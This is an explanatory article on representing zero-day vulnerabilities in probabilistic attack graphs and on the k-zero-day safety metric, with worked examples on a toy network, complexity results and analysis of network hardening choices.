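# Representing zero-day and unknown vulnerabilities in probabilistic attack graphs

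## What is an attack graph, and why are unknown flaws missing from it?

An attack graph maps the ways an intruder could move step by step through a computer network towards something the defender wants to protect. Researchers proposed the first ones in the 1990s, and they became popular in the early 2000s. Wachter (2023) compared 70 named varieties in *Graph Models for Cybersecurity*. Defenders use attack graphs to decide what to fix first, since a flaw that looks minor on one machine may be a necessary step in a longer attack.

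A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method of attack that uses it. Most vulnerabilities that defenders handle are public, meaning that someone has reported them and they are listed in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. The software's maker has usually issued a patch for them. A zero-day vulnerability is unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. A zero-day exploit is an exploit that uses such a vulnerability.

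In *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015) describe the logical attack graph, which most probabilistic work uses. Its nodes are either conditions, such as "the attacker has a user account on this server", or exploits. An arrow from a condition to an exploit marks a pre-condition, which must hold before the attacker can run the exploit. An arrow from an exploit to a condition marks a post-condition, which the attacker gains by running the exploit. An attack path is a sequence of exploits, each made possible by starting conditions or earlier steps, that ends at the asset, the condition the defender most wants to deny the attacker.

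These graphs normally assume that an attacker never loses a privilege once gained. This assumption is not always true, but it keeps the graph manageable because the order of independent steps no longer matters. Older graphs used one node for each possible state of the whole network, so they grew very rapidly as machines were added.

### A network that looks secure

In *k-Zero Day Safety*, Wang, Jajodia and colleagues use a toy network to show what such a graph leaves out. The attacker is outside, on host 0. Host 1 runs a web server and ssh, the standard program for remote login. Host 2 runs only ssh. A firewall allows all outbound connections and blocks connections from outside to host 2. The asset is root privilege, meaning full control, on host 2.

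One possible step is an attack from host 0 on the ssh service of host 1. It has three pre-conditions: the service runs on host 1, host 0 can connect to host 1, and the attacker has some privilege on host 0. Its post-condition is that the attacker has the privilege that ssh runs with on host 1. That privilege is a pre-condition for attacking ssh on host 2, which host 1 can reach but host 0 cannot.

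An ordinary attack graph includes the step only if ssh has a published flaw. If none of the services has one, the graph contains starting conditions but no exploits, and no path leads to host 2. The administrator then concludes that the network is secure.

The administrator has to choose a policy for iptables, the packet filter on host 1. Policy 1 leaves the default settings, which accept every request. Policy 2 lets only listed addresses reach ssh on host 1, and host 0 is not on the list. The graph has no attack path under either policy, so judged by the graph alone, Policy 1 is better because it takes no work and anyone outside can log in.

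The two policies offer different protection if ssh has a flaw that nobody has reported. Under Policy 1, an attacker who knows of the flaw can use it against host 1 and then host 2. Under Policy 2, the attacker cannot reach ssh from outside and first needs another flaw, such as one in the web server or iptables. The attacker therefore needs one zero-day vulnerability under Policy 1 and two under Policy 2, and k-zero-day safety counts this difference.

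The omission follows from how the tools work. MulVAL, an analyser that Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, built at Princeton, is a clear case. A scanner on each machine compares the installed software with formal descriptions of reported bugs and lists the matches. A second database supplies the effect of each bug: whether an attacker can exploit it remotely or only from an account on the machine, and what the attacker gains. General rules then chain these facts together. By one such rule, an attacker can run code on a host if

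- a program on the host contains a flaw,
- the flaw is remotely exploitable and yields the program's privileges,
- the program listens on some network port, and
- the attacker can send traffic to that port.

The scanner and the bug database supply the first two facts, and without an entry for the flaw the rule never fires.

The method works well for published flaws. On a network with seven hundred users, MulVAL's scanner found four flaws on the workstations. Only one, in the image library libpng, gave a remote attacker a way in, and the administrators patched it. The other three required a local account, which only trusted users had, so judging by the listed flaws alone, the administrators could leave them unpatched and avoid a reboot.

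### From a graph to a probability

A plain attack graph shows whether a path exists, and a Bayesian attack graph also gives the chance that an attacker reaches the end of it. In *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*, Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray treat each condition as a variable that is true if the attacker has attained it and false otherwise. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which lists the chance that it is true for every combination of states of its parents, the nodes with arrows leading into it.

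Each table follows one of two rules. If the attacker needs all of a node's parents (AND), the node's probability is the product of the exploits' success probabilities, or zero if any parent is false. If any one parent is enough (OR), the node's probability is one minus the probability that every available exploit fails.

Their worked example concerns root privilege on a file-transfer (FTP) server, with two ways in. An outside attacker can go through a flaw in the FTP program, with a 0.85 chance of succeeding at the first step and 0.65 at the second. Or the attacker can go through a flaw in ssh, with chances of 0.70 and 1.00. The OR rule gives this table for root:

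| FTP step achieved | ssh step achieved | Probability of root |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1.00 |
| yes | no | 0.65 |
| no | yes | 1.00 |
| no | no | 0 |

Assume the attacker is certain to try. The ssh step succeeds with probability 0.70 and always leads to root. In the other 0.30 of cases, the attacker can use the FTP route, which adds 0.30 × 0.85 × 0.65, or about 0.166, so the total probability of reaching root is about 0.866. If root required both routes, the AND rule would give 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 1.00, or about 0.39.

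Poolsappasit and colleagues add a fourth node, the attacker, and set the chance of a remote attack at 0.7, based on the administrator's judgement. This lowers the result to 0.606. Muñoz-González and colleagues object to adding this node because evidence that an intruder has taken one machine then raises the probability for every other machine, even on unrelated branches, since it shows that someone is attacking. The arithmetic is right, but it mixes whether anyone is attacking with how far an attacker would get. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore set the attacker's node to 1, so that the graph estimates only how far an attacker would get.

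The fourth node also shows why an exact calculation must account for dependence between steps. Both first steps depend on whether anyone attacks at all, so they tend to occur together. Combining their overall probabilities (0.595 and 0.49) as though they were independent would give 0.69 for the fourth node instead of 0.606. A brute-force table that tracks this dependence would fill 8,192 gigabytes for a graph of only 40 nodes. Muñoz-González and colleagues showed that a standard shortcut, the junction tree algorithm, can handle graphs of hundreds of nodes.

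Exploit probabilities for published flaws usually come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10 on features such as how an attacker reaches it and how complex the attack is. Defenders can't score a flaw they haven't seen because they don't know its features.

Converting CVSS scores into probabilities is rough even for published flaws. Poolsappasit and colleagues multiply three of the component ratings together and double the result. Muñoz-González and colleagues divide a sub-score by ten because they have no better method, and concede that the result does not account for the attacker's skill or whether the attacker knows of an exploit. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from NIST, the US standards institute that runs the national vulnerability database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". Scores are also becoming scarcer. In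 2026, after CVE filings had risen 263% in five years, NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry and limited its own severity scores to those that meet set priorities, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Changing CVE Enrichment for Vulnerability Database*.

The bottom row of the table above excludes unknown flaws because it gives the attacker no chance of gaining root without one of the two listed flaws. This assumes that no other way in exists. Muñoz-González and colleagues make the assumption openly and exclude zero-day vulnerabilities from their basic model. Poolsappasit and colleagues suggest that an administrator worried about zero-day attacks could replace the zeros with larger values, but they leave the choice of values to the administrator.

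### Four events in one phrase

Choosing that number is hard partly because "zero-day risk" can refer to any of four events.

1. Existence: the product contains a flaw that its makers do not know about.
2. Discovery: someone has found it.
3. Possession: this particular attacker holds a working exploit for it.
4. Use: the attacker uses the exploit here, on this network.

Each event requires the one before it, so the probability of the whole chain is the chance of existence, times the chance of discovery given existence, times the chance of possession given discovery, times the chance of use given possession. With invented figures of 0.95, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the result is 0.019. Two analysts could therefore put the risk of a zero-day in ssh at 95% and 2% without disagreeing, if the first means the chance that the flaw exists and the second means the chance of the whole chain.

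Multiplying the first three figures gives the possession probability, 0.038, which is the probability that a particular attacker holds a working exploit for a particular product at a given time. It varies greatly between attackers, whereas the existence of a flaw depends only on the software.

The evidence also differs for existence, discovery, possession and use. Whether a flaw exists depends on the code, and whether anyone has found it depends on how many people are searching that code. Whether the attacker has an exploit for it depends on the attacker's skill and money. Whether the attacker uses the exploit depends on what they stand to gain from this network and on the risk of exposing an exploit that would have worked elsewhere. Exposure matters because a zero-day attack lasts only until someone discloses the flaw and the maker fixes it.

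Wang and colleagues draw a similar division when they argue that one attacker will seldom be able to use several unknown flaws together, because each flaw must be open at the time, affect the particular network, and be one that the attacker can exploit. They assign no probabilities to these conditions and assume, as a worst case, that nobody can measure which unknown flaws are more likely to exist.

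The distinction also changes the arithmetic. Muñoz-González and colleagues assume that success against one host does not alter the chance of success against another, which may be tolerable for published flaws. The assumption fails badly for a zero-day, because whether the flaw exists, whether it has been discovered and whether the attacker has an exploit for it are the same for every machine that runs the program. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 chance of holding an exploit for ssh, and the exploit always works. Under Policy 1 in the toy network, the chance of getting through host 1 to host 2 is 0.1, but a graph that treated the two ssh services as independent would give 0.01.

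### Early ways of asking "what if"

Analysts could add unknown flaws to attack graphs before anyone tried to give those flaws probabilities. The MulVAL tool supported this from the start. Ou and colleagues imagined an administrator asking, "Will my network still be secure if two CERT advisories arrive tomorrow?" (CERT is a body that publishes warnings of new flaws.) To answer this, MulVAL adds a hypothetical bug to its list of facts, applies its usual rules, and checks whether the attacker can now reach anything the security policy forbids. It then repeats the process with the next hypothetical bug. For two bugs, it tries every pair of different programs.

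The number of combinations to try grows quickly with the number of hypothetical bugs. With 20 programs, there are 20 single bugs to try and 190 pairs. On a simulated network of 1,000 hosts running 20 programs, the search took 12 seconds for one hypothetical bug and 273 seconds for two, on an office PC of the time. Ou and colleagues thought this was acceptable because the analysis isn't urgent.

A hypothetical bug belongs to a program rather than a single machine, so a flaw in ssh would affect both hosts in the toy network. A search that assumes one such bug would therefore find a way to host 2 under Policy 1 but not under Policy 2, a difference that the ordinary graph misses. However, MulVAL treats the firewall's behaviour as a fixed list of permitted connections, so its published rules do not cover a flaw in the firewall itself, which Wang and colleagues do allow for. The search also assumes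 that the flaw exists and that the attacker can use it, and does not estimate how likely either is, so the result is only a yes or no.

According to Wang and colleagues, *Modeling modern network attacks and countermeasures using attack graphs* (Ingols, Chu and colleagues, 2009) assumes a single zero-day vulnerability in one application at a time and ranks the applications by how serious the consequences would be. In the toy network under Policy 1, ssh would rank first, because one flaw in it would give an attacker both hosts, while a flaw in the web server alone would give only host 1. This ranking helps a defender decide which program to isolate or watch most closely. But it compares applications within one network, and the administrator choosing between the two iptables policies needs to compare two configurations of the network.

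## How does k-zero-day safety count the unknown flaws an attacker needs?

k-zero-day safety rates a network by the number of unknown flaws an attacker would need, without estimating how likely any of those flaws is. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) introduced it in a conference paper and extended it in a journal article in 2014. The number k is the smallest number of distinct zero-day vulnerabilities with which an attacker could reach the asset. If k is 0, published flaws are enough. If k is 1, the attacker needs a single unknown flaw in the right place.

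Critics of security metrics had argued that nobody can measure unknown flaws. Studying software or attackers helps little, because software flaws are less predictable than hardware faults and the process of finding flaws and developing exploits appears chaotic. Scores for published flaws measure how hard a flaw is to exploit, whereas the difficulty with a zero-day is finding it. Wang and colleagues accept these objections and look for a security metric that does not require measuring unknown flaws. They were partly inspired by k-anonymity, which expresses the privacy of a data set as a whole number, whatever the data are about.

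### What goes into the model

The model contains hosts, services, privileges and connections. Hosts include network devices such as firewalls, since these have flaws too. Services are either remote, such as ssh, or security services, such as iptables, that block access to something else. Connections include those that a firewall blocks, such as the one from host 0 to host 2 in the toy network, because an attacker who breaks the firewall could reopen them.

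The model leaves out programs that an intruder can attack only from inside a machine. An intruder with an account could install new programs, so no list of local programs would be complete. Most machines also expose only a few services to the network, which keeps the model small.

K-zero-day safety assigns one hypothetical flaw to every remote service, and each connection to that service gives one zero-day exploit of the flaw. As with the ssh attack described earlier, the pre-conditions of each exploit are the service, a connection to it and some privilege on the source host. The exploit gives the attacker the privilege that the service runs with. Exploiting a security service also restores whatever that service was blocking, so breaking iptables on host 1 exposes the ssh service behind it.

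Each privilege on a host also gets one escalation exploit. Its pre-conditions are the privileges of the services on that host, and its post-condition is the new privilege. For example, if ssh runs as an ordinary user, an attacker who has compromised ssh can use the escalation exploit to become root. Wang and colleagues include this step so that the model can reflect the benefit of isolation, such as a sandbox or virtual machine that confines an intruder to the service they compromised. They do not model how escalation works.

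These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. A real flaw may need more than the three pre-conditions and may give the attacker less than the model assumes. The model also gives each service a single flaw, which the attacker can reuse wherever the service runs. Within the model, k therefore tends to be too low. But the model leaves out some attacks, such as a time bomb (code planted to go off later), which needs no network connection. If such an attack is possible, the attacker may need fewer flaws than k.

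Exploits of published flaws stay in the graph but add nothing to the count. Like misconfigurations and trust relationships between machines, they act as shortcuts for the attacker. The analyst can represent an insider by giving the attacker a privilege at the start. An insider on host 1 of the toy network needs only a flaw in ssh to take host 2, so k is 1 under either iptables policy. Assuming insiders on every host would be more cautious, but every network would then get the same bad result, and no change to a network could improve its result.

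Building this graph requires reading the configuration of each host, because a network scan misses the services and connections that a firewall hides. An analyst also can't build it by adding zero-day exploits to an existing attack graph. The tool that made the existing graph may have discarded published flaws that no attacker could reach, and a zero-day may make some of them reachable.

### When two exploits count as one

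The count depends on a relation that marks pairs of exploits as not distinct. Two exploits are not distinct if they use the same vulnerability, as when the attacker breaks ssh on two hosts. They are also not distinct if one breaks a service on a host, the other escalates to a privilege on the same host, and nothing isolates the service from that privilege. In that case the attacker gets the privilege by breaking the service and needs no second flaw.

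To score an attack path, take its zero-day exploits and find the largest set in which every pair is distinct. The size of that set is the path's score, and k is the lowest score of any path that reaches the asset:

k = min over attack paths q of ( max size of F ), where F is a set of zero-day exploits in q and every two members of F are distinct.

The metric takes the minimum over paths because the attacker will choose the one that needs the fewest unknown flaws. It uses the maximum so that each flaw on a path counts once, however often the attacker uses it.

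Wang and colleagues use "2-zero day safe" as shorthand for an asset with k = 2, which can wrongly suggest that it withstands any two zero-days. Strictly, they call an asset safe for every number of zero-days below k, so an asset with k = 2 can withstand any one zero-day but not every pair.

For a network with several assets, the metric is the average of their k values, weighted by how much each asset matters. This average can hide a weak point. Two equally valuable assets with k values of 1 and 5 average 3, although an attacker needs only one unknown flaw to compromise the first. An asset can also be a combination of conditions. If the attacker has to destroy both a file and its backup, the asset is "root on the file server and root on the backup server", and only paths that achieve both count.

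### The two iptables policies

An attacker can get into host 2 of the toy network in three ways. The table shows how many distinct flaws each way requires, assuming for now that breaking ssh gives root directly.

| Attack path | Policy 1 (accept all) | Policy 2 (listed addresses only) |
|---|---|---|
| ssh on host 1, then ssh on host 2 | 1 | 2, since the attacker must first break iptables |
| Web server on host 1, then ssh on host 2 | 2 | 2 |
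| Firewall, then ssh on host 2 directly | 2 | 2 |
| k (the lowest) | 1 | 2 |

Policy 2 changes only the first row, but that row determines k under Policy 1. The attack there has two steps that both use the same flaw. Counting steps would give 2 for this path, so it would show no difference between the policies.

### A relation that is not transitive

The 2014 article lists which of the eight exploits in this network are distinct, assuming that nothing isolates ssh or the web server from root. Its entries for the three exploits that concern the web server, ssh and root on host 1 are as follows.

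| | Web server | ssh | Escalation to root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | – | distinct | not distinct |
| ssh | distinct | – | not distinct |
| Escalation to root | not distinct | not distinct | – |

The web server exploit pairs with the escalation, and the escalation pairs with the ssh exploit, but the web server and ssh exploits are distinct because they use different flaws. The relation is therefore not transitive, although Wang and colleagues sometimes call it an equivalence relation, which must be transitive.

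The definition uses the size of the largest set of pairwise distinct exploits. Here, that set contains the web server and ssh exploits, so the score is 2. Sorting the exploits into groups and counting the groups would give 1, because all three would fall into one group, as if the web server and ssh shared a flaw. The set has to be the largest because a set that starts with the escalation can include neither of the other exploits and would also give 1. A finite path always has a largest set, and its size is unique even when several sets tie, so the definition gives a number whether or not the relation is transitive.

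The definition does not always give the intended number. Suppose ssh runs as an ordinary user, so that the path under Policy 1 has three explicit steps: ssh on host 1, ssh on host 2, and escalation to root on host 2. One flaw is still enough, because the attacker uses it twice and nothing isolates ssh from root. But under the article's list, the first and last steps are distinct because they concern different hosts, so the path scores 2. Every other path also scores at least 2, so the definition taken literally makes k equal to 2 under both policies, and the example no longer separates them.

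The value is 1 again if exploiting ssh on host 2 yields root directly, because the path then has no escalation step. Wang and colleagues omit that step from the diagram that introduces the example. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues also note in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2013) that the outcome for a nearly identical network depends on whether ssh yields root directly. An analyst can avoid the error by giving each exploit the highest privilege that the service fails to protect, and keeping separate escalation steps for services with real isolation.

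### Why finding k is hard

A person can list every path in the toy network, but the number of paths grows very quickly with the size of the network. Wang and colleagues prove that finding k is NP-hard, so no known method can find it in polynomial time for every graph.

To prove that finding k is hard, Wang and colleagues start from a problem already known to be hard, which is to find the attack with the fewest exploits in an ordinary attack graph. They put a new zero-day exploit in front of each published one, so that the attacker must run both or neither. Relabeling the published exploits as zero-days wouldn't work, because zero-day exploits have fixed pre-conditions that a published exploit may not share. For an exploit between two machines, the added step can represent breaking a personal firewall that shields the service. Because the added exploits are all distinct, every path needs exactly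 as many zero-days as it has published exploits, so a fast way of finding k would also find the smallest attack.

Finding the smallest attack is hard because one step can serve several purposes. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) proves this for attack trees whose branches share steps. An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal into sub-goals. The proof turns a logic puzzle into an attack tree. Each variable becomes two possible steps, one for "true" and one for "false", and the attacker must take at least one of them. Each constraint becomes a sub-goal that any of several steps would achieve. With 50 variables, every attack has at least 50 steps, and an attack with exactly 50 exists if and only if the puzzle has a solution. Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is a standard NP-hard problem, so finding the smallest attack is NP-hard too.

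Reusing flaws makes the problem hard even if no exploit needs more than one earlier step. *On Efficient Data Transfers Across Geographically Dispersed Datacenters* (2019) includes a short proof about a row of points with several labelled links between each point and the next. Getting from one end to the other using the fewest different labels is equivalent to set cover, the NP-hard problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. If the points are machines and the labels are flaws, an attacker moving along a row of machines that each expose several services faces the same problem. Breaking into the first machine takes one flaw whichever service the attacker picks, but the best choice depends on what the later machines run.

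Wang and colleagues also state that the problem is NP-complete, which requires a quick way to check the score of any given path. They treat the existence of such a check as obvious, but finding the largest set of pairwise distinct items is NP-hard for arbitrary relations, so their claim needs further argument when the relation is not transitive. The proof that finding k is hard does not depend on this check, because all the zero-days in the proof are distinct.

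### Three ways to compute it

The most direct procedure works backwards from the asset. It replaces each condition with the exploits that could produce it, joined by "or", and each exploit with itself and its pre-conditions, joined by "and". Starting conditions drop out because they are already true. What remains is a logical formula made only of exploits, which the procedure rewrites in disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives that are each a set of exploits joined by "and". For the toy network under Policy 2, with the escalation step included, the list is:

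- web server on host 1, ssh on host 2 from host 1, escalation on host 2; or
- iptables on host 1, ssh on host 2 from host 1, escalation on host 2; or
- firewall, ssh on host 2 from host 0, escalation on host 2.

Each alternative scores 2, so k is 2. The attacker could also break iptables, then ssh on host 1, then ssh on host 2, but this path contains everything in the second alternative, so it doesn't count as a separate one.

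The procedure gives an exact answer, but the list can become enormous. If an attacker must pass through 20 hosts in a row and each exposes two services, the list contains 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, alternatives.

An administrator may only need to know whether k reaches some threshold, such as 3. To check this, Wang and colleagues search forwards from the starting conditions. The search first applies every published exploit it can, since these don't count towards k. If it has reached the asset with fewer than three distinct zero-days, the network fails. If it has already used three, it abandons that branch. Otherwise it tries each zero-day exploit that is now possible and repeats the process. If no branch reaches the asset with fewer than three, the network passes, although its true k may be much higher.

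Wang and colleagues give the running time as |C| × |E₁|² × |E₀|ˡ, where C is the set of conditions, E₁ the published exploits, E₀ the zero-day exploits and l the length of the longest path the search must follow. They conclude that the time is polynomial if the threshold is fixed, which is too optimistic when a flaw recurs across the network. A path that uses one ssh flaw on 30 hosts in succession has 30 steps and a score of 1, so l can be large even when the threshold is small.

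An analyst can avoid this by searching over flaws rather than exploits, as Ou and colleagues did with hypothetical bugs in MulVAL. With 20 services and no separate privilege-escalation flaws, there are 1,140 sets of three flaws to try and 4,845 sets of four, however long the paths are.

The running time still grows quickly with the threshold, and a better algorithm is unlikely to change that in general. *How to navigate through obstacles?* (2017) studies the problem of crossing a graph while touching at most k colours. The problem is W[1]-complete even if each colour appears on at most two points, which in a network would correspond to each flaw occurring on at most two hosts. W[1]-completeness is strong evidence that the exponent in the running time has to grow with k.

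The third procedure, which Wang and colleagues describe in full in the 2014 article, treats k as a shortest path. It is fast under two assumptions. First, an attack on one host needs at most one privilege on another host, as when the attacker uses each machine only as a stepping stone to the next. Second, exploits that are not distinct lie on the same host or on hosts close together. The graph then reduces to a map of conditions with the exploits as the distances between them.

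An ordinary shortest-path method adds up distances as it goes, but here an exploit may share a flaw with one the procedure reaches later. For each point, the procedure therefore records the number of flaws counted so far and a set of exploits it cannot count yet. As it works back from host 2 in the toy network, it keeps the ssh exploit in that set because ssh may appear again on host 1. It counts the exploit when no further match is possible.

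If both assumptions hold perfectly, the running time is roughly the number of zero-day exploits times the fourth power of the number of hosts. The second assumption fails when every machine in a network runs the same ssh program, because the set of uncounted exploits keeps growing. Such networks are common, and they are also where counting distinct flaws differs most from counting steps.

### Building only part of the graph

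All three procedures need the complete graph in advance, which may be impractical for a large network. Albanese and colleagues build it as they search and leave out the parts that cannot affect the answer. They divide the task into three stages.

The first stage tests whether k reaches a minimum that the administrator chooses. It builds the graph outwards from the starting conditions and drops any path once it has used that many distinct zero-days. If a path reaches the asset with fewer, the network is not secure enough and the administrator has to change it.

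If the network passes, the second stage searches for an upper limit on k. It follows the most promising exploits first and keeps only the best few partial paths at each point. The score of any path that reaches the asset is an upper limit on k. If the limit is low enough for an exact search to be practical, the third stage runs one, reusing the graph built so far and ignoring paths that score above the limit.

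In their tests, the first stage took about 20 seconds on a graph of 80,000 nodes with the minimum set at three. It usually built less than half of the graph, and the share fell as the graphs grew. The second stage could finish in under 20 seconds on a graph of almost 90,000 nodes, though keeping more partial paths slowed it considerably.

The upper limit was less precise. When the search kept only one partial path at each point, the limit averaged about 1.4 times the true k, so a network with a k of 5 might appear to have a k of 7 and look safer than it is. In the toy network under Policy 1, a search that starts with the firewall finds the path through the firewall and ssh and returns a limit of 2, although an attacker needs only one flaw. Keeping more partial paths reduced the error. However, Albanese and colleagues could measure the error only on graphs small enough to find the true k by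 brute force. The largest of these had 341 nodes, less than 0.5% of the size of the largest graphs in the speed tests.

They did not report timings for the exact stage, which they expected to take no longer than the first. As printed, the exact stage stops as soon as it reaches the asset and returns the lowest score found by then. A longer path that reuses a flaw could score lower, so the answer may be too high. An administrator could check it by running the first stage again with the minimum set to that answer. The first stage is the most useful of the three for deciding whether a network is safe enough, because it looks for low-scoring paths that a quick search for an upper limit can miss.

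### From a count to a risk

A higher k means lower risk only if, as Wang and colleagues assume, attackers seldom have several suitable flaws at once. If flaws occur independently, the probability that an attacker has all k falls exponentially as k rises. Wang and colleagues mention this exponential decline but do not rely on it, and they adopt no statistical model.

Even when exploits are independent, k does not determine the probability of compromise. Suppose the attacker has an independent 0.1 chance of holding a working exploit for each of the four services in the toy network. Under Policy 1, an ssh exploit is enough, so the chance of reaching host 2 is 0.1. Under Policy 2, the attacker needs ssh and any one of the web server, iptables and the firewall. The chance of holding at least one of those three is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271, so the chance of reaching host 2 is 0.0271. If only one two-flaw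 path existed, it would be 0.01. Moving from k = 1 to k = 2 therefore cuts the risk by a factor of 3.7 rather than 10, because three different paths need only two flaws, and k does not reflect how many paths share the minimum.

Ranking networks by k can give the wrong order if some services are much weaker than others. A network that an attacker can compromise through one flaw in a well-tested service has a k of 1, even if the chance that the attacker holds an exploit for it is only 0.01. A network that requires flaws in two poorly written services, with a 0.3 chance for each, has a k of 2 but is more likely to be compromised, with a chance of 0.09. Wang and colleagues accept that some products are safer than others and suggest adding weights or probabilities as an extension, but this would bring back the estimates the count was designed to avoid.

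The premise is even weaker if an attacker who has one exploit is more likely to have another, as a state with a stockpile would be. In the extreme case where anyone who has one of two exploits also has the other, requiring both adds no protection. Wang and colleagues suggest that, if researchers can estimate how many zero-days are available on a given day, defenders should keep the count but require a larger k when more are available.

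## Which changes to a network raise the count, and which do not?

Earlier work mostly treated network hardening as a yes-or-no problem. The administrator disables services or connections until no chain of published flaws reaches the asset, and judges the sets of changes that achieve this only by cost. These changes only raise k above 0. Wang and colleagues redefine hardening as raising k, so an administrator can look for the highest k that a budget allows or the cheapest way to reach a given k.

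The usual defensive measures can all raise k. Running different products on different machines, or isolating services, stops the attacker from reusing a flaw. Removing services, tightening firewall rules and patching published flaws can force the attacker onto a longer path. A backup means a saboteur has to compromise a second machine. Intrusion detectors force the attacker to avoid hosts that would raise an alarm. But none of these measures raises k in every network, as the 2014 article shows with several small networks.

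### Small changes, recounted

The table gives k before and after each change, counted from the attack paths in the article. Different services have different flaws unless stated otherwise.

| Change | k before | k after |
|---|---|---|
| Replace three identical web servers with three different ones | 2 | 2 |
| Use different programs on two file-transfer (FTP) servers | 3 | 3 |
| Leave an unneeded service running, with no published flaw | 4 | 4 |
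| Someone publishes a flaw in that service | 4 | 3 |
| Add a backup server at location a | 2 | 2 |
| Add it at location b | 2 | 1 |
| Add it at location c | 2 | 3 |
| Move a host behind another firewall | 3 | 2 |

In the first network, the attacker has to take one of three web servers and then break ssh on the server behind them. This path takes two flaws even if the web servers all run the same program and one flaw exposes all three, because the attacker needs only one of them. The two FTP servers are a less obvious case because each can reach the other, but the attacker still needs only one of them, between a web server and a file-sharing service, so k stays at 3. Diversity raises k only if it stops the attacker from reusing a flaw on every path that sets the minimum, as a second ssh program would in the toy network under Policy 1.

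Diversity in the wrong place can also raise the risk of compromise in a way that k does not reflect. *Network Diversity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two machines, either of which lets the attacker through. If both run the same product, the attacker has a 0.08 chance of being able to exploit that product and then a 0.9 chance of success on each machine. The chance of getting through is 0.08 × (1 − 0.1²), or 0.0792. If the machines run different products, each with its own 0.08 chance of being compromised, the chance of getting through is 1 − 0.92², or 0.1536. Diversifying nearly doubles the risk because it gives the attacker two products to try.

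The unneeded service is rsh, an old program for running commands on another machine, and it runs on an administrator's computer. Without it, the attacker needs flaws in a web server, ssh and two different firewalls. With it, the attacker can use a flaw in rsh instead of a flaw in one of the firewalls, so k is still 4. If someone then publishes a flaw in rsh, that step no longer counts and k falls to 3, even though the administrator has changed nothing. A published flaw in the FTP service elsewhere in the network doesn't affect k, because going through that machine doesn't shorten the attacker's path. By this measure, patching rsh is more urgent than patching FTP.

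At the start of the backup example, an attacker can compromise a file server by exploiting two unknown flaws, one in a mail server and one in the file-sharing service. Two web servers in the network have a published flaw.

- At location a, the backup runs the same file-sharing service within reach of the same machines, so the flaw that takes the original also takes the copy.
- At location b, the attacker can reach the backup through the two web servers using only the published flaw. The administrator has also let the backup connect to the original, so one flaw in the file-sharing service now takes both.
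- At location c, the attacker must first break an FTP server, which adds a third flaw.

The rise to 3 at location c applies to a saboteur, who has to take both machines. A thief needs only one copy, so the asset is "root on the original or root on the backup", and k at location c is still 2 because the old path to the original remains open. An extra copy can never raise k against theft, since it removes no existing paths.

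In the firewall example, host 3 has a personal firewall with a published flaw. As a temporary fix, the administrator moves the host behind an inner firewall, removes the personal one and adds rules meant to keep access as it was. Before the move, one path requires unknown flaws in FTP, file sharing and ssh, and the other requires flaws in FTP, the inner firewall and a web server. Wang and colleagues count two flaws for each path, but each requires three. After the move, host 3 can connect directly to a web server that the inner firewall used to shield from it. The attacker can then break a web server, an FTP server, a second web server and a second FTP server with only two flaws, because each flaw works twice. The count, k, therefore falls from 3 to 2, which fits the article's conclusion that the move lowers k by one.

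### Measuring what is left to gain

Wang and colleagues define three further measures to show which kind of change is worth trying. Effective diversity compares k with the lowest and highest values it could take if only the overlap between flaws changed:

effective diversity = (k − k_min) / (k_max − k_min)

k_min is the count if one flaw works everywhere, and k_max is the count if every exploit needs its own flaw. In the toy network, if breaking ssh gives root directly, k_min is 1 and k_max is 2 under either iptables policy. Effective diversity is therefore 0 under Policy 1 and 1 under Policy 2. Running a different ssh program on one host would raise k only under Policy 1. Wang and colleagues also get 1 for Policy 2. If the analyst keeps a separate escalation step, the formula counts that step as distinct too, so k_max rises to 3 and effective diversity under Policy 2 drops to 0.5. In that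 case, the score falls short of 1 because the network lacks isolation, not diversity.

Effective patching is k divided by the value k would have if the administrator patched every published flaw. In the rsh example, this ratio is 3/4 while the rsh flaw is open and 1 once the flaw is patched. Patching the FTP service does not change it. The effect of a patch also depends on the network's layout. In the backup example, the flaw in the web servers does not affect k until the backup goes to location b. Effective patching then drops to 1/2, because k is 1 and would be 2 if the web servers were patched.

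Conditional safety is the amount by which k rises if the administrator removes one starting condition, such as a service or a connection. In the toy network under Policy 2, removing ssh from host 2 closes every path, so its conditional safety is infinite. Blocking host 0's connection to the firewall closes only the path through the firewall. Wang and colleagues calculate that this raises k by 1, because they score the other two paths at 3. But all three paths score 2 by their own list of distinct exploits, so k stays at 2 and the conditional safety is 0. Once that connection is blocked, cutting the link between hosts 1 and 2 would make host 2 unreachable. Removing the web server instead would leave the path through iptables, and k would still be 2.

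The same calculation gives 0 for removing the iptables packet filter, which is misleading because the list of paths it uses was drawn up with the filter in place. Without the filter, the network would be as open as under Policy 1 and k would fall to 1. An analyst has to rebuild the graph before judging any change that removes a protection.

### Diversity as a share of what is possible

A simpler way to measure diversity is to count the products in a network. *Modeling Network Diversity for Evaluating the Robustness of Networks against Zero-Day Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) borrows a refined count from ecology that adjusts for some products being more common than others. Four machines split evenly between two products have an effective number of 2, while a split of three to one gives about 1.75. Dividing the effective number by the number of installed copies gives the paper's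 first measure, d1. This measure is suitable for analyzing a worm that infects whatever it can, but it doesn't account for the order in which an attacker has to compromise the machines.

Their second measure, d2, follows the attack paths:

d2 = (fewest distinct products on any path) / (fewest steps on any path)

The minimums in the numerator and denominator may come from different paths. In their example, an attacker who starts outside the network wants to control machine D. Machines A, B and D run the same web server program, C runs ssh, and D also runs rsh. A firewall blocks direct access to B.

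| Attack path | Steps | Distinct products |
|---|---|---|
| Web on A, ssh on C, rsh on D | 3 | 3 |
| Web on A, ssh on C, web on D | 3 | 2 |
| Web on A, web on B, ssh on C, rsh on D | 4 | 3 |
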